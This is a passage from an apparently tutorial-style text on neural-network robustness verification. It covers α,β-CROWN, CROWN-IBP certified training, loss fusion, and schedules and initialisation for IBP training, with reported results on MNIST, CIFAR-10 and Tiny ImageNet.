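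Chiu and colleagues instead keep the tilted shape by describing the pre-activation values as the set the weight matrix produces from the previous layer's ellipsoid. Finding the best lines for this set would require solving a large semidefinite program at every step. They replace the program's matrix constraint with a stricter condition that is quick to check, so the lines remain valid but may be somewhat looser. They also optimise each line's slope freely instead of taking it from α-CROWN.

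On five networks without Lipschitz regularisation, this certified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more images than the best earlier method, or 27 to 63.5 points more with branch and bound. For an adversarially trained MNIST network at ℓ2 radius 0.25, β-CROWN certified 2.5% of images, the original SDP-CROWN 33%, and the new method with branch and bound 96.5%, taking seven seconds per image on average. The PGD limit was 98.5%, so a β-CROWN failure under ℓ2 is very weak evidence that the network is vulnerable. On networks with Lipschitz regularisation, the version without branch and bound gained only 2 to 11.5 points over the original SDP-CROWN, which was already close to the PGD limit on some of them.

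### Competition results and unsolved problems

α,β-CROWN combines slope optimisation, split multipliers and branch and bound in one tool, and its developers have since added cuts and clipping. In 2021 it won the second edition of VNN-COMP with the highest total score, and Wang and colleagues report that it verified the most instances on eight benchmarks. According to Kern and colleagues, it won every edition through 2025, and it won again in 2026. Six wins in a row are good evidence that it is the best general choice for a user who wants to try only one verifier. But the competition ranks tools against each other under a time limit, so first place doesn't mean that a tool solved most of the problems. The ranking also can't rule out programming errors in a tool whose mathematics is sound.

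Many ordinary image classifiers still cannot be fully certified, even at small radii. On CNN-B-Adv, the CIFAR-10 network in the table of certified accuracies, 65.0% of images survive PGD at radius 2/255 and β-CROWN certifies 46.5%, leaving 18.5% undecided. Network size alone does not explain this gap. On an MNIST network with only eight layers of 100 neurons, Wang and colleagues certified 62.0% of images against a PGD limit of 82.0%, although they spent most of the time budget tightening the pre-activation bounds with a mixed-integer solver. On a CIFAR-10 residual network, by contrast, they certified 24.8%, exactly the PGD limit.

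As the radius grows, more neurons become unstable, which multiplies the possible cases, and each unstable neuron's triangle gets bigger. Faster bounds only delay the point at which verification runs out of time. The number of unstable neurons also depends on the weights, and CNN-B-Adv was trained to resist attacks rather than to keep that number low.

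## Training a network with CROWN-IBP

The verifiers described so far take a network's weights as given. Certified training changes the weights to improve the bound.

### A loss that covers the whole box

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the margins. If $y$ is the true class and $m_i$ is the margin against wrong class $i$, the loss is

$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-m_i}\Big).$$

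It is close to 0 when every margin is large, and raising any margin lowers it. So if a verifier supplies lower bounds $\underline m_i$ that hold over the whole box $S$, putting them into the formula gives an upper bound on the loss at any allowed input:

$$\max_{x\in S}L(x)\;\le\;\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-\underline m_i}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the certified loss. It can be higher than the true worst-case loss because the margin bounds are loose, and because it combines the worst value of every margin even though different margins may reach their minimum at different inputs. With two classes there is only one margin, so the second problem does not arise.

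Adversarial training instead uses the loss at the point that PGD finds, which can be lower than the true maximum.

Gradient descent can minimise the certified loss because the bounds are functions of the weights. IBP computes them using matrix products, absolute values and ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues describe this calculation as a second network with the same depth as the original, which takes the two corners $x_0-\varepsilon$ and $x_0+\varepsilon$ as inputs and returns the margin bounds. This second network classifies an image correctly if and only if IBP proves the original network robust on that image. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that its simple structure makes IBP easier to optimise than linear relaxations.

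Network A shows how the weights adapt. Replace the weight 1 on $x_2$ by $w$ in both first-layer neurons, so that they compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+wx_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-wx_2)$. The true smallest margin is 0.5 for every $w$ between 0 and 1, but the IBP bound is

$$m\ge 0.5-2w.$$

At $w=1$ this bound is −1.5, as found earlier. Gradient descent on the certified loss shrinks $w$. Once $w$ is below 0.25, the bound is positive and IBP certifies the network. The network was already robust, and training only made its robustness easier to prove. Shrinking $w$ doesn't reduce clean accuracy here, but it can in a real classifier, where $x_2$ may carry useful information.

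### Training with IBP alone

Gowal and colleagues minimise κ times the ordinary loss on the original image plus (1 − κ) times the certified loss from IBP. They lower the clean-loss weight κ slowly from 1 to 0.5 while the radius ε grows from 0 to its final value. In their ablation tests, they found that ε had to grow gradually. They also found that training with a final radius larger than the one used for testing improves results on test data.

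Network A illustrates why a small radius helps at first. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.5 raises IBP's margin bound from −1.5 to +0.5 and lowers the certified loss from 1.70 to 0.47. The network can learn to classify while the bounds are still informative, then adapt as they widen.

IBP training is also fast. Gowal and colleagues report that one epoch on their small MNIST network, using one Titan Xp GPU, takes 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps, and two minutes with the convex adversarial polytope.

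The difficulty is the start of training. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how quickly IBP intervals widen in a network with random weights. If each neuron has $n$ inputs, the average width changes from one layer to the next by the factor

$$\frac n2\,\mathbb E|W|,$$

where $\mathbb E|W|$ is the average absolute weight. With the widely used Xavier initialisation, this factor is $\sqrt n/4$. A 3 by 3 convolution with 64 input channels has $n=576$ and widens the intervals sixfold. A fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs widens them 45-fold. In DM-large, the factors for the five hidden layers after the first would be about 6, 6, 8.5, 8.5 and 45, which multiply to more than 100,000.

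Such bounds give a very large certified loss, and the easiest way to reduce it is to shrink the weights until every class gets nearly the same score. With ten classes, this lowers the loss to about $\ln 10\approx 2.30$, but the network can no longer tell the classes apart. Shi and colleagues report that without a long, gradual schedule, certified training easily diverges or gets stuck at a degenerate solution.

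They also found that IBP training tends to switch neurons off. A neuron that is inactive over the whole box does not loosen the bounds on later layers. Too many inactive neurons leave the network with little capacity, and shorter training schedules produce more of them.

Existing theory on when IBP training succeeds covers only very small radii. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a network with one hidden layer, where only that layer's weights are trained, in infinitesimally small steps. It proves that if the layer is wide enough and the radius ε is small enough, training very probably reaches a point where IBP certifies every training example. The largest ε the theorem allows shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube of the number of training examples, so for a dataset of 60,000 images it is almost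 certainly far below the radii used in practice. Widening the network does not extend the guarantee to larger radii.

### Mixing in the CROWN-IBP bound

Zhang and colleagues replace the IBP margin bounds in the certified loss with a mixture:

$$\kappa\,L(\text{clean})+(1-\kappa)\,L\big((1-\beta)\,\underline m_{\text{IBP}}+\beta\,\underline m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}\big).$$

The mixing weight β ranges from 0 to 1. At β = 0 the training loss is identical to Gowal and colleagues' loss, and at β = 1 its certified part uses only the CROWN-IBP bound.

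The mixture is sound because a weighted average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one. If neither bound exceeds the true smallest margin, their average cannot exceed it either. This holds for each wrong class separately, so the mixed margins still give a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss. For Network A as a two-class problem, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$:

| Margin used | Value | Loss |
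|---|---|---|
| IBP bound (β = 0) | −1.5 | 1.70 |
| Equal mixture (β = 0.5) | −1.125 | 1.41 |
| CROWN-IBP bound (β = 1) | −0.75 | 1.14 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.47 |

Averaging the two losses instead of the two margins would also be sound, but slightly looser, because the loss is a convex function of the margins. On Network A, it gives a loss of 1.42.

When κ is above 0, however, the total loss may no longer be an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, because it includes the clean loss, which is usually lower. On Network A the clean loss is 0.20, and with κ = 0.9 and β = 1 the total is 0.29, which is less than the true worst-case loss of 0.47. A low total loss is therefore not evidence of robustness, but this does no harm because the certificate comes from running a verifier after training.

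In Network A, the CROWN-IBP bound becomes positive when the weight $w$ falls below about 0.37, while the IBP bound becomes positive only below 0.25. The tighter bound therefore requires a smaller change to the weights. At the start of training, when the IBP bounds are extremely loose, it can keep the certified loss in a range where gradient descent makes progress. Zhang and colleagues tracked the average difference between the two bounds for DM-large on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It was large when ε began to grow and close to zero by the time ε reached its final value. By then the networks had learned weights for which IBP alone was nearly as tight.

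### The original schedule and the reasons for it

Training begins with ordinary epochs that use only the clean loss. During the ramp that follows, ε grows from 0 to its final value while κ and β change linearly. The network then trains at the final settings until the end. These are the schedules for the main CROWN-IBP results:

| | MNIST, tested at 0.2 to 0.4 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 |
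|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 epochs | 320 epochs | 320 epochs |
| Ramp | 50 epochs | 1,600 epochs | 1,600 epochs |
| All training | 200 epochs | 3,200 epochs | 3,200 epochs |
| Final training radius | 0.4 | 8.8/255 | 2.2/255 |
| β | 1 to 0 | 1 to 0 | 1 throughout |

Halfway through the MNIST ramp, at epoch 35, β is 0.5. If κ is to end at 0, it is 0.5 too, so the clean loss counts for half of the total, and each margin in the other half is the plain average of the IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds. (The appendix of the paper describes β as increasing, but the values it gives go from 1 to 0.)

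The ramp gives the weights time to adapt to wider bounds. If it is too short, the certified loss may jump as ε grows and then stay near $\ln 10$, or the network may keep its clean accuracy while the verifier proves almost nothing. One IBP run in the stability tests below had the second outcome, with a standard error of 54.12% and a verified error of 97.93%.

The choice of κ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, keeping κ at 0 throughout training gave a verified error of 66.94% and a standard error of 54.02%. Lowering κ from 1 to 0.5 during training gave 69.55% and 45.47%, so verified error was 2.6 points higher and standard error 8.6 points lower. The second network would be better for many applications, although papers usually report the lowest verified error in the abstract. The final value of κ matters much more than the initial one.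 Zhang and colleagues recommend lowering κ from 1 to 0 as a safe starting point, and raising the final value if the clean accuracy is too low. If κ is 0 from the start, there is no clean loss to stabilize training, and IBP in particular may fail to converge.

Training starts with β = 1 because IBP bounds are loose early on. The reason for ending at 0 is less certain. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with the convex adversarial polytope and tracked the norm of one layer's weights. The norm did not grow during training, and at a radius ε of about 0.2 it began to shrink while the verified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing and the verified error changed little. They conjecture that linear relaxations restrict the weights too much when ε is large. The evidence is indirect because they compared CROWN-IBP with a different relaxation, not with CROWN-IBP at β = 1.

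They did not tune β either. They set its final value to 0 where earlier work had found IBP better than linear relaxation, and to 1 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where linear relaxation had done better. A user with a new dataset has no earlier results to go by and should probably try both. The verifier should match the final β, since a network that finishes training on IBP bounds can look much worse when verified with CROWN.

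### Results from 2019 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues presented CROWN-IBP at the ICLR conference in 2020. They trained DM-large with both IBP and CROWN-IBP, with κ kept at 0, lowered from 1 to 0, or lowered from 1 to 0.5. The table gives each method's lowest verified error across these settings, with the same network's standard error in brackets. All figures are percentages of the test set. The earlier results are Gowal and colleagues' IBP-verified figures, except at 2/255, where the best earlier result came from a faster 2018 version of Wong and Kolter's method.

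| Test radius | CROWN-IBP | Their own IBP runs | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.24 (1.17) | 2.75 (1.08) | 2.92 (1.06) |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.13 (1.82) | 4.75 (2.12) | 4.53 (1.66) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 7.02 (1.82) | 8.47 (2.12) | 8.21 (1.66) |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 12.06 (2.17) | 14.80 (2.74) | 15.01 (1.66) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.03 (28.48) | 55.19 (39.22) | 46.11 (31.72) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.94 (54.02) | 70.81 (58.43) | 68.44 (50.51) |
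| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 76.80 (66.06) | 78.12 (68.97) | none |

CROWN-IBP has the lowest verified error in every row, but the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. At 2/255, it beats the earlier result by only eight images out of 10,000, which is effectively a tie, though its standard error is also three points lower. At 8/255, Gowal and colleagues told Zhang and colleagues that reaching 68.44% had required an extra adversarial training loss. Without that loss, their method gave 73.52%, which is the figure Zhang and colleagues use for comparison. But Zhang and colleagues' own IBP runs, on a better schedule, reached 70.81%. The fairest comparison is between runs with the same κ, which gives an improvement of 3.1 to 4.3 points.

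At the larger radii on MNIST, CROWN-IBP trained for 200 epochs and IBP for the 100 that Gowal and colleagues had used. The longer schedule does not explain CROWN-IBP's gain. IBP got worse by one or two points when trained on it, and CROWN-IBP still reached 7.01% at a radius of 0.3 and 12.84% at 0.4 on the shorter schedule.

The comparison at 2/255 also mixes two verifiers. The CROWN-IBP networks were trained with β = 1 and their errors were computed with the CROWN-IBP bound, while the IBP networks' errors were computed with IBP. A stronger verifier would probably have lowered the IBP networks' verified errors, but not below their errors under PGD, which were at least 49.72%. The CROWN-IBP network with a verified error of 46.03% is therefore more robust. The same argument applies at 8/255, where the IBP networks' PGD errors were at least 68.14%.

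The clean accuracies are low by ordinary standards. Gowal and colleagues' conventionally trained CIFAR-10 classifier had a standard error of 16.66%, compared with 54.02% for the CROWN-IBP network with the best certified accuracy at 8/255. CROWN-IBP still improved the trade-off between standard and verified error. At a verified error of 70%, it reduced the standard error from roughly 55% to 45%.

In Zhang and colleagues' results for the smallest architecture, DM-small, IBP had slightly lower verified errors than CROWN-IBP at 8/255 for two of the three κ settings, such as 73.04% against 73.51%. These are exceptions to their claim that CROWN-IBP beats IBP for every architecture and every κ. All these figures are from 2019 and 2020. Kaulen and colleagues retuned both methods, along with newer ones, for a 2026 comparison.

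### Stability across architectures

A result on one well-tuned network is little evidence of how hard a method is to use, so Zhang and colleagues trained 18 smaller architectures on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10, each on a single graphics card. They varied the length of the ramp from 10 to 60 epochs on MNIST and from 30 to 120 on CIFAR-10, and recorded the best, median and worst verified error in each group of architectures. The table gives some results for the longest ramps.

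| Networks and radius | κ | IBP: best, median, worst | CROWN-IBP: best, median, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 small, 0.3 | 1 to 0 | 9.96, 12.09, 21.0 | 9.69, 11.33, 15.23 |
| MNIST, 10 small, 0.4 | 0 | 16.72, 18.89, 37.42 | 15.38, 18.57, 24.56 |
| MNIST, 8 medium, 0.3 | 0 | 10.43, 10.83, 11.99 | 7.46, 8.47, 8.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 medium, 2/255 | 0 | 55.47, 56.41, 58.54 | 49.57, 50.83, 52.59 |
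| CIFAR-10, 8 medium, 8/255 | 1 to 0.5 | 74.84, 75.59, 97.93 | 73.48, 74.69, 76.66 |

On the small MNIST networks, CROWN-IBP and IBP have similar medians, and CROWN-IBP mostly improves the worst case, which fits the idea that tighter early bounds prevent failed runs. The medium networks at 0.3 improved on every measure, so CROWN-IBP did more there than prevent failures. With κ at 0 and a short ramp, IBP failed to converge reliably on all the architectures. At the other κ settings, CROWN-IBP did better than IBP at each ramp length.

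These tests vary the architecture much more than the random seed. Zhang and colleagues repeated only a set of MNIST runs, training ten of the small networks with CROWN-IBP five times each. The standard deviation of the verified error was usually 0.3 points or less, and the largest was 0.9. They give no standard deviation for DM-large on CIFAR-10, but they retrained it on graphics cards instead of the TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips) used for the main results. The verified error changed from 46.03% to 45.50% at 2/255 and from 66.94% to 67.11% at 8/255, so differences of about half a point between published CIFAR-10 results mean very little.

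### Overfitting at small radii

The stability tests used the same radius for training and testing, which caused overfitting at small radii on MNIST. One network trained at radius 0.1 had a verified error of 0.01% on the training images and 5.63% on the test images. The earlier linear relaxation method had reached 3.67% on the test set. Zhang and colleagues suggest that linear relaxation avoids the problem because it restricts the weights, which helps at small radii and hurts at large ones.

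To test this, they added a small penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which raised the training error to 0.98% and lowered the test error to 3.60%. The penalty helped less on the same architecture at a radius of 0.2, where it reduced the test error from 6.06% to 5.48%. A shorter ramp also helped at small radii, apparently because it acts as early stopping.

The main results used a simpler remedy, which was to train at a larger radius than the test radius (0.2 for a test at 0.1). DM-large then reached 2.24%, although it is also a different architecture. Running the verifier on some training images as well as held-out ones can reveal overfitting. If the error is much higher on the held-out images, the remedy is a larger training radius or a weight penalty. If the error is high on both sets, the likely cause is the schedule or a network that is too small.

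### Training times

Zhang and colleagues measured the following total training times in seconds. For the convex adversarial polytope, they used a faster approximation with 50 random projections. They trained every model on one RTX 2080 Ti, except DM-large, which they trained on four.

| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Convex adversarial polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smallest | 245 | 371 | 1,708 |
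| MNIST, large single-card network | 1,032 | 3,649 | 160,794 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 1,407 | 4,137 | 51,145 |
| CIFAR-10, DM-large | 40,496 | 91,288 | not measured |

Training DM-large takes about 11 hours with IBP and 25 hours with CROWN-IBP. Across all the networks timed, CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP. Based on the operation count, it could take up to about nine times as long with ten classes. The measured ratio is smaller partly because training needs the backward pass only while β is above 0. The CIFAR-10 schedule where β falls to 0 needs it for 1,600 of its 3,200 epochs. At 2/255, β stays at 1, so training needs the backward pass until the end.

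With 200 classes, the backward pass needs 199 rows of coefficients per image instead of nine, unless training uses loss fusion.

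## Training with many classes and shorter schedules

The original CROWN-IBP requires a lot of computation because its backward pass carries one row of coefficients per wrong class and its CIFAR-10 schedule runs for 3,200 epochs. In the auto_LiRPA paper, Xu and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of classes with a technique called loss fusion. Shi and colleagues trained with plain IBP bounds and shortened the CIFAR-10 schedule to 160 epochs by changing the network and its starting weights and adding two penalties.

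### Bounding the loss directly

Training needs only one number per image, the certified loss, but CROWN-IBP bounds every margin separately to get it. Loss fusion makes the loss itself the output of the computational graph. Write the cross-entropy loss from the previous section as

$$L=\log S,\qquad S=1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-m_i}.$$

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the logarithm of any upper bound on $S$ is an upper bound on the loss. To bound $S$, suppose IBP has placed each margin $m_i$ in an interval $[l_i,u_i]$. The function $e^{-m}$ is convex, so its chord over this interval is a valid upper line, just as for a ReLU:

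$$e^{-m_i}\le e^{-l_i}-s_i\,(m_i-l_i),\qquad s_i=\frac{e^{-l_i}-e^{-u_i}}{u_i-l_i}.$$

Adding these lines gives

$$S\le 1+\sum_{i\ne y}\big(e^{-l_i}+s_il_i\big)-\sum_{i\ne y}s_i\,m_i.$$

Each margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so the final sum is too. It has one coefficient per hidden neuron, however many classes there are. The backward pass then takes this single row down to the input. (The theorem in the main text of the paper calls the result a lower bound on $S$, but the proof correctly treats it as an upper bound.)

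Counting two forward passes for IBP and one for each row of the backward pass, and ignoring the gradient computation, one certified loss costs roughly this many forward passes:

| Classes | One row per wrong class | Loss fusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 3 |
| 200 | 201 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 3 |

### When the fused bound is looser

Fusion can make the bound tighter or looser. Take two wrong classes with margins $m_1=x$ and $m_2=-x$, where $x$ lies in [−1, 1]. Bounding the margins separately gives a lower bound of −1 for each and a loss of 1.86, although no input makes both margins −1. With fusion, the chords that bound the two exponentials have the same slope, so $x$ cancels in their sum and the bound is 1.41, the exact worst-case loss.

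Network A shows the opposite. It has only one margin, so nothing can cancel. IBP bounds the margin to [−1.5, 1.5], and the chord over this interval is well above the curve at −0.75, the lower bound from the backward pass. The fused loss is 1.49, between 1.14 for ordinary CROWN-IBP and 1.70 for IBP.

Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never looser if both methods use the same limits on the margins, but they note that this condition usually fails in practice. Fusion needs limits on the margins before its backward pass starts, so it takes them from IBP, while ordinary CROWN-IBP uses the tighter lower limits from its own backward pass.

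CROWN's area rule for choosing the slopes of the lower lines can give a worse bound than IBP, as it did for Network B. Setting every lower slope to 0 prevents this, and Xu and colleagues suggest doing so when training ReLU networks with loss fusion.

### Tiny ImageNet and downscaled ImageNet

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 by 64 pixel photographs. Downscaled ImageNet has ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk, here also to 64 by 64 pixels. At NeurIPS 2020, Xu and colleagues presented the first certified training with LiRPA bounds on either dataset. Gowal and colleagues had already done certified training at this scale, using IBP on 64 by 64 ImageNet images.

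The Tiny ImageNet schedule had 800 epochs, including 100 of ordinary training and a 400-epoch ramp. The mixing weight β fell from 1 to 0 during the ramp, so training ended with IBP bounds. The verified errors also come from IBP. The table gives error rates in percent at radius 1/255 for a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN-7) and three more complicated architectures.

| Network | IBP: standard | IBP: verified | Loss fusion: standard | Loss fusion: verified |
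|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 78.54 | 87.96 | 78.42 | 87.31 |
| DenseNet | 78.40 | 86.87 | 77.96 | 85.44 |
| WideResNet | 73.54 | 85.15 | 72.18 | 84.14 |
| ResNeXt | 78.94 | 87.70 | 78.58 | 86.95 |

The best network classifies 28% of the test images correctly and certifies 16%. Loss fusion lowers the verified error on all four architectures, by 0.7 to 1.4 points. Errors under PGD hardly differ between the two training methods and are slightly higher with loss fusion for DenseNet and WideResNet. Loss fusion may therefore make networks easier to certify rather than more robust.

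On downscaled ImageNet, a WideResNet trained for 240 epochs had a standard error of 83.77% and a verified error of 91.27%, also at 1/255. Gowal and colleagues' IBP network had errors of 84.04% and 93.87%, respectively. The WideResNet's verified accuracy of 8.7% is far better than chance with 1,000 classes, but too low for most uses. These figures are of historical interest, since later methods have done much better on Tiny ImageNet.

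Xu and colleagues also measured the time per epoch and total memory on four GTX 1080 Ti cards, with batches of 100 Tiny ImageNet images:

| Network | Ordinary training | IBP | Loss fusion | Memory: ordinary | Memory: loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 57 s | 112 s | 163 s | 4.2 GB | 10.6 GB |
| DenseNet | 135 s | 319 s | 514 s | 8.6 GB | 34.8 GB |
| WideResNet | 133 s | 408 s | 636 s | 10.9 GB | 39.1 GB |
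| ResNeXt | 93 s | 191 s | 338 s | 4.3 GB | 11.7 GB |

Loss fusion takes 2.9 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training here, which matches the paper's summary of three to five times. Without fusion, all four networks ran out of memory at this batch size. When each method uses the largest batch that fits in memory, fusion takes 4.4 to 9.4 times as long, because ordinary training gains more from large batches.

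Two of the networks could train without fusion, but only with very small batches. CNN-7 was limited to 12 images across the four cards and took 4,344 seconds per epoch. With fusion, it used a batch of 600 and took 98 seconds. At those speeds, the 400 epochs of the ramp would take 20 days without fusion and 11 hours with it. Fusion made training 44 times faster for CNN-7 and 47 times faster for ResNeXt, which is less than the two orders of magnitude the paper claims but still enough to make the training practical.

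On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best network trained with loss fusion had a verified error of 66.62% after 2,000 epochs. The original CROWN-IBP network had 66.94% after 3,200 epochs. The difference in error is too small to mean much, and 2,000 epochs is still a very long schedule for such a small dataset.

### Starting with narrower intervals

Long schedules partly make up for bad starting weights. For a neuron with $n$ inputs, standard initialisations scale the weights in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. This suits an ordinary forward pass, where terms of different signs mostly cancel. But interval widths are multiplied by the absolute values of the weights and summed, so nothing cancels and each layer widens the intervals by the factor proportional to $\sqrt n$ described in the previous section.

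Shi and colleagues choose the weights to keep the average width constant. For weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average absolute weight is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma$. Setting the growth factor to 1 gives

$$\frac n2\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\sigma=1,\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{n}.$$

A residual connection needs an extra correction because it adds the widths of two paths, which doubles the total. Halving the weights that follow it cancels the doubling.

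Kaiming initialisation, which many researchers use for ordinary ReLU networks, makes the intervals grow even faster than Xavier does. In plain IBP training on CIFAR-10, it gave a verified error of 68.07%, against 67.01% with Xavier. This agrees with the theory, but the difference of about one percentage point is small given how much wider the initial intervals are.

Small weights also reduce the differences between the network's ordinary outputs, which can slow learning early in the ramp, when ε is close to zero and the task is nearly ordinary classification.

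### Batch normalisation and two penalties

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each neuron's pre-activation to mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. Shi and colleagues compute the mean and variance from unperturbed images and use the same values when computing bounds. Earlier certified networks used batch normalisation in only some layers or not at all. Even the CNN-7 of Xu and colleagues lacked it after the hidden fully connected layer.

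Batch normalisation helps IBP mainly by centring the intervals near zero, so fewer neurons are inactive over the whole box. In one test on CIFAR-10, 90.6% of neurons were inactive without batch normalisation and 75.9% with it, while the share of always-active neurons rose from 7.4% to 21.3%. The verified error fell from 69.91% to 65.58%. Using only the shift or only the rescaling gave about half of this improvement.

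Batch normalisation partly undoes the effect of the new initialisation, because dividing by a small standard deviation widens the intervals again. In the first epoch, the last layer's intervals were still about a hundred times narrower with the new initialisation than without it, but most of this advantage disappeared within a few epochs.

Shi and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the loss during the ramp. The first keeps the intervals narrow. If $w_0$ is the average interval width at the input and $w_k$ the average width at hidden layer $k$, the penalty for $H$ hidden layers is

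$$\frac2H\sum_{k=1}^{H}\max\Big(0,\;\frac12-\frac{w_0}{w_k}\Big).$$

The penalty is zero as long as no layer's intervals are more than twice as wide as the input's. Without batch normalisation, the network could avoid it simply by shrinking all its outputs.

The second penalty balances active and inactive neurons. For each layer, it compares the two groups' contributions to the mean and variance of the interval centres, and it applies when one group contributes more than twice as much as the other. Both penalties fade to zero as ε reaches its final value, so the last phase of training uses only the certified loss from IBP.

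The table shows the effect of each change on CNN-7, trained for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The figures are error rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Plain IBP training with | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| no changes | 57.08 | 69.43 |
| batch normalisation in every layer | 53.80 | 67.01 |
| batch normalisation and new initialisation | 54.59 | 67.63 |
| batch normalisation and both penalties | 52.45 | 66.34 |
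| all three | 51.72 | 65.58 |

Batch normalisation accounts for 2.4 points of the 3.9-point reduction in verified error. The new initialisation does not help by itself, but it lowers the error by 0.8 points when the penalties keep the intervals narrow. The initial weight on the penalties needs little tuning, since values from 0.1 to 2 gave average verified errors between 65.42% and 66.91%.

### The shorter schedule

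The 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 consist of one epoch of ordinary training, 80 epochs in which the radius ε increases, and 79 at its final value. ε grows exponentially during the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that, so it stays small while the network starts to learn.

| Dataset and radius | Earlier result | Epochs | Shi and colleagues | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 12.06 | 200 | 11.03 | 70 |
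| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.62 | 2,000 | 65.58 | 160 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 84.14 | 800 | 82.36 | 80 |

These are verified errors in percent. The new MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are averages, and the best runs reached 10.82% and 65.03%. The earlier results are single runs, so it is fairer to compare them with the averages than with the best runs.

The initialisation and the penalties contributed little to the improvement on Tiny ImageNet. Plain IBP with full batch normalisation reached 82.84% on the same schedule, half a point worse than with them. Shi and colleagues also padded the cropped training images back to full size and tested on whole images, while Xu and colleagues used 56 by 56 crops for both training and testing. The earlier figure of 84.14% came from a WideResNet, which had a lower standard error than the new CNN-7 (72.18% against 74.29%).

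With the shorter schedule, CIFAR-10 training took 2.6 hours on one RTX 2080 Ti. The original CROWN-IBP training took about 101 GPU-hours, and the 2,000-epoch version with loss fusion took about 58. Nearly all of the saving comes from the shorter schedule, since each epoch of the ramp takes slightly longer than with plain IBP (64 seconds instead of 55).

### When to use each method

For ten classes and a small radius, keeping the CROWN-IBP bound until the end of training and leaving out loss fusion works best. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Shi and colleagues obtained a verified error of 43.61% this way, compared with 47.15% for their improved IBP training. Adding loss fusion to the same CROWN-IBP training raised the error to 60.44%. The looser fused bound probably hurts more here because β stays at 1 and training never switches to IBP.

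At 8/255, the improved IBP training is the better choice. On the 160-epoch schedule with batch normalisation, it had a verified error of 65.58%, compared with 66.93% for CROWN-IBP without loss fusion and 68.8% with it. Adding the new initialisation or the penalties to CROWN-IBP made no significant difference. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because CROWN-IBP's bounds are already tighter, and because it is less likely to switch neurons off, since its relaxation is exact for active neurons as well as inactive ones.

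CROWN-IBP needs loss fusion to be computationally practical with hundreds of classes, but improved IBP training is still the better starting point. In 80 epochs of CNN-7 training on Tiny ImageNet with a 20-epoch ramp, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion reached a verified error of 83.35%, compared with 82.36% for improved IBP. Loss fusion tends to need a longer schedule of several hundred epochs.

In their 2026 retuning study, Kaulen and colleagues likewise ran CROWN-IBP without loss fusion on CIFAR-10 because this generally gave better results. On Tiny ImageNet, they found that CROWN-IBP did better with less weight on Shi and colleagues' penalties than earlier work had used, so this weight is worth tuning again for each method.

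## Choosing how tight the training bound should be

At large radii, training with CROWN bounds usually produces worse certified networks than training with IBP bounds, even though CROWN certifies more images than IBP on an ordinary network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) measured both effects for five bounds in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. One of the five, hBox, uses IBP's constant limits for unstable neurons and exact linear formulas for everything else. CROWN-IBP here means training with the mixing weight β fixed at 1.

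The paper measures tightness by counting how many test images each bound certifies on a normally trained MNIST network at radii from 0 to 0.07. The second column of the table gives the average certified radius, calculated from the areas under the paper's curves of these counts. The other columns give certified accuracy in percent after training and verifying with the same bound, at radius 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

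| Bound | Average radius, ordinary network | MNIST, convolutional | Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.007 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 0.018 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.022 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 24.3 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.030 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 0.034 | 70.2 | 30.2 | out of memory |

On the ordinarily trained network, CROWN certifies radii nearly five times as large as IBP does. When the bounds are used for training, CROWN falls 16.6 points behind IBP on the same architecture. Training does not completely reverse the ranking, since CROWN-IBP narrowly beats IBP on Fashion-MNIST.

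Training with hBox ends nine points lower than training with IBP on CIFAR-10, apparently because gradient descent fails to find good weights that exist. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so with the weights for which IBP certifies the most images, hBox certifies at least as many. The best possible hBox network therefore cannot be worse than the best possible IBP network. This argument holds for a fixed set of images, but the table counts test images, so some overfitting is also possible.

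### Why CROWN fails on IBP-trained networks

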